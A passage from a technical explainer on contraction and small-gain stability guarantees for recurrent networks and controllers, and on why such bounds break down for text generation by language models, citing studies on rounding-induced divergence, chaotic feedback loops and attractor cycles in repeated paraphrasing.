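Contraction can lead to a correct answer if the network also meets a condition that depends on the task. An observer, for example, is a program that estimates the hidden state of a physical system from a few measurements. Suppose an observer contracts and, whenever its estimate is exactly right, its next estimate is right too. Then the system's true path is one of the paths the observer can follow. Because all of these paths converge to one another, every estimate converges to the truth. If the one-step prediction is off by at most ρ, the final error is at most a constant times ρ/(1 − κ).

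Revay and colleagues trained such an observer on a simulated chemical reaction along a line, with one sensor in the middle. Starting from a wrong estimate, the observer quickly converged to the true state, while an ordinary simulation started from the same estimate never did. But the error bound requires ρ to hold for every possible state and input, and ρ is measured only on samples during training.

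### A controller and the system it controls

A controller's output changes the system it controls, which changes the controller's next input. Two contracting systems can become unstable when connected in this way. For example, the controller h → 0.5h + p and the controlled system p → 0.5p + h each have κ = 0.5 on their own, but if h and p both start at 1, they grow by half at every step.

The small-gain condition rules this out. Let γ₁ be the Lipschitz constant of the controller's response and γ₂ that of the system's, both measured over whole sequences as for RENs. If a disturbance of size d enters the system, its output changes by some amount y. The controller reacts by at most γ₁y, so

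y ≤ γ₂(d + γ₁y)

If γ₁γ₂ is below 1, this rearranges to y ≤ γ₂d/(1 − γ₁γ₂), so the effect of the disturbance stays bounded. In the example both constants are 2, so their product is 4 and the condition fails. If each passed only 0.2 of its state to the other, the constants would be 0.4 and the pair would settle.

This condition can be demanding. For example, a REN with γ = 10 meets it only if the controlled system's constant is below 0.1. Bullo and colleagues also describe a small-gain condition for controllers that can run only a few iterations of an optimisation algorithm before they must act. That condition helps an engineer decide how many iterations to run and how often to take measurements.

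When the system is linear and its equations are known, Revay and colleagues avoid the small-gain limit. Their controller runs a model of the system alongside the real one, and the REN's only input is the difference between the measured output and the model's prediction. The model also receives the REN's control signal, so the signal's effect cancels out of that difference and never returns to the REN as input. Any contracting REN therefore keeps the whole system stable.

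This argument assumes that the system is linear, that the model is exact, and that any part of the system's state that the controller can't influence or the sensors can't detect dies away on its own. If the model is wrong, the prediction error includes some of the effect of the REN's own action, and this feedback can make the loop unstable again.

The researchers tested this on a simple simulated system with a limit of 5 on the control signal. The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) reacted strongly to small disturbances and more weakly to large ones, so it could cancel the small ones without exceeding the limit. A linear controller has to react in proportion to the disturbance, so its response was too weak for all of them and it never brought the output to zero. The proof covers stability but not the limit of 5, which the researchers enforced only on the training disturbances.

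### Why the bounds fail for generated text

A language model also receives its own output as input. At each step it scores every possible token, a program chooses one, and the model takes the text so far plus that token as its next input.

Even if a small change in the model's input provably changes the scores only slightly, it can still change which token is chosen. If the two best tokens score 2.000 and 1.999, raising the lower score by 0.002 changes the choice. The next input then contains a different token, whose vector may be far from the original token's. The choice of token has no finite Lipschitz constant at a tie, so bounds on the separate passes do not combine into a bound on the whole text. This is true even of a looped model whose internal state converges exactly for every token.

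The margin argument behind robustness certificates still works. If the program always picks the highest-scoring token and no score ever moves by as much as half the gap between the top two, the entire text stays the same. But a single narrow gap is enough to break this guarantee. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives how often this happens when random noise of standard deviation σ disturbs the scores. For small σ, the chance that the top token changes is about

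ρσ/√π

where ρ is the density of gaps near zero. If 1% of positions have a gap below 0.1, ρ is about 0.1. With σ = 0.01, the chance is only 0.056% per token, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 43%, if we treat the tokens as independent.

Rounding errors alone can change the text a language model generates. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) compared running a prompt alone with running it in a batch of 32, which changes the rounding slightly. In 16-bit arithmetic, all three prompts tested produced a different token within 4 to 14 steps, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of the three outputs changed. The same kind of disturbance never changed a classification with a clear margin, because a classifier produces a single output that isn't fed back as input.

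Replacing the choice of token with a smooth average removes the discontinuity but not the sensitivity. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed language models the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probabilities each model had just given them. The prompt stayed fixed and each new average replaced the last, whereas in ordinary text generation the text keeps growing.

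The derivative of this loop depends on the temperature T, a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities. Near a tie between scores, the derivative grows like 1/T as T falls. Jones proved that the loop contracts above a certain temperature, but for one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that temperature is at least 2,700. Without other changes to the model, chaos occurred only at temperatures up to about 1.9, so the proven bound, though correct, is far too high to show at which temperatures the loop settles.

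At lower temperatures, the loop either repeated a short text or wandered chaotically. Jones could switch between the two by changing the temperature or by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state. Changing only how the program grouped runs into batches altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic runs but only 7 of 192 periodic ones.

For one setting, Jones also used arithmetic that tracks every rounding error to prove that a cycle of eight states attracts nearby states. The guarantee applies to a complete transformer, but only for states near that cycle. At another setting, a two-state cycle and a three-state cycle both attract nearby states, so the starting state can determine which one the loop reaches.

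### Cycles in repeated rewriting

If a language model always picks the most likely token and its texts have a maximum length, repeatedly feeding its output back in must eventually produce a text it has already produced, because there are only finitely many possible texts. There are so many that this doesn't help predict what happens in practice, but experiments have found near-repetition within a few rounds.

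In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked language models to paraphrase a sentence, then to keep paraphrasing the result, for 15 rounds. The texts soon began to alternate between two similar groups. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in rounds 7 and 9 and "acts as a protection" in round 8.

They measured this by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier. A score of 1 means the two are always identical. On English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. In a related test, a single paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, equivalent to a score of 0.32. The cycles are therefore clear but inexact, since even a score of 0.86 means an average difference of 14% over two rounds.

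The pattern was hard to break. It persisted through random changes of prompt and switching between four models. Raising the temperature made the texts vary more, but they still alternated until they became nonsense. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Translating a text back and forth produced similar cycles, as did polishing it. When the model was also given the previous version and had to avoid it, the cycle grew to three steps.

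Wang and colleagues suggest that cycles arise in reversible tasks such as paraphrasing, where the original text is also a valid paraphrase of the new one. Their procedure also encouraged repetition by keeping the most probable of ten candidates in each round. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycles, so an ordinary user who accepts the first paraphrase may see weaker cycles too.

Other feedback loops are much less predictable. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran GPT-4o-mini for 30 steps and grouped the final texts by similarity. When each output was appended to a growing text, two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time, because the model sampled its tokens randomly.

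Kaplanski also inserted new text partway through a run. When the program kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs ended outside their original group after an insertion of 400 tokens. When it kept everything, around 50% did, and 75% to 80% did after an insertion of 1,500 tokens. The shorter memory reduced the lasting effect of the disturbance, much as contraction would, but it did so by deleting older text, and it would delete an important instruction in the same way.

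These regularities help predict the form of later texts. After several rounds of paraphrasing with GPT-4o-mini, the next version is likely to resemble the version two rounds before it. The models with stronger cycles also tended to preserve the original meaning better. But a faithful paraphrase of a false sentence is also false, so a mistake from the first round can persist in every later one as what Kaplanski calls "a stable hallucination".
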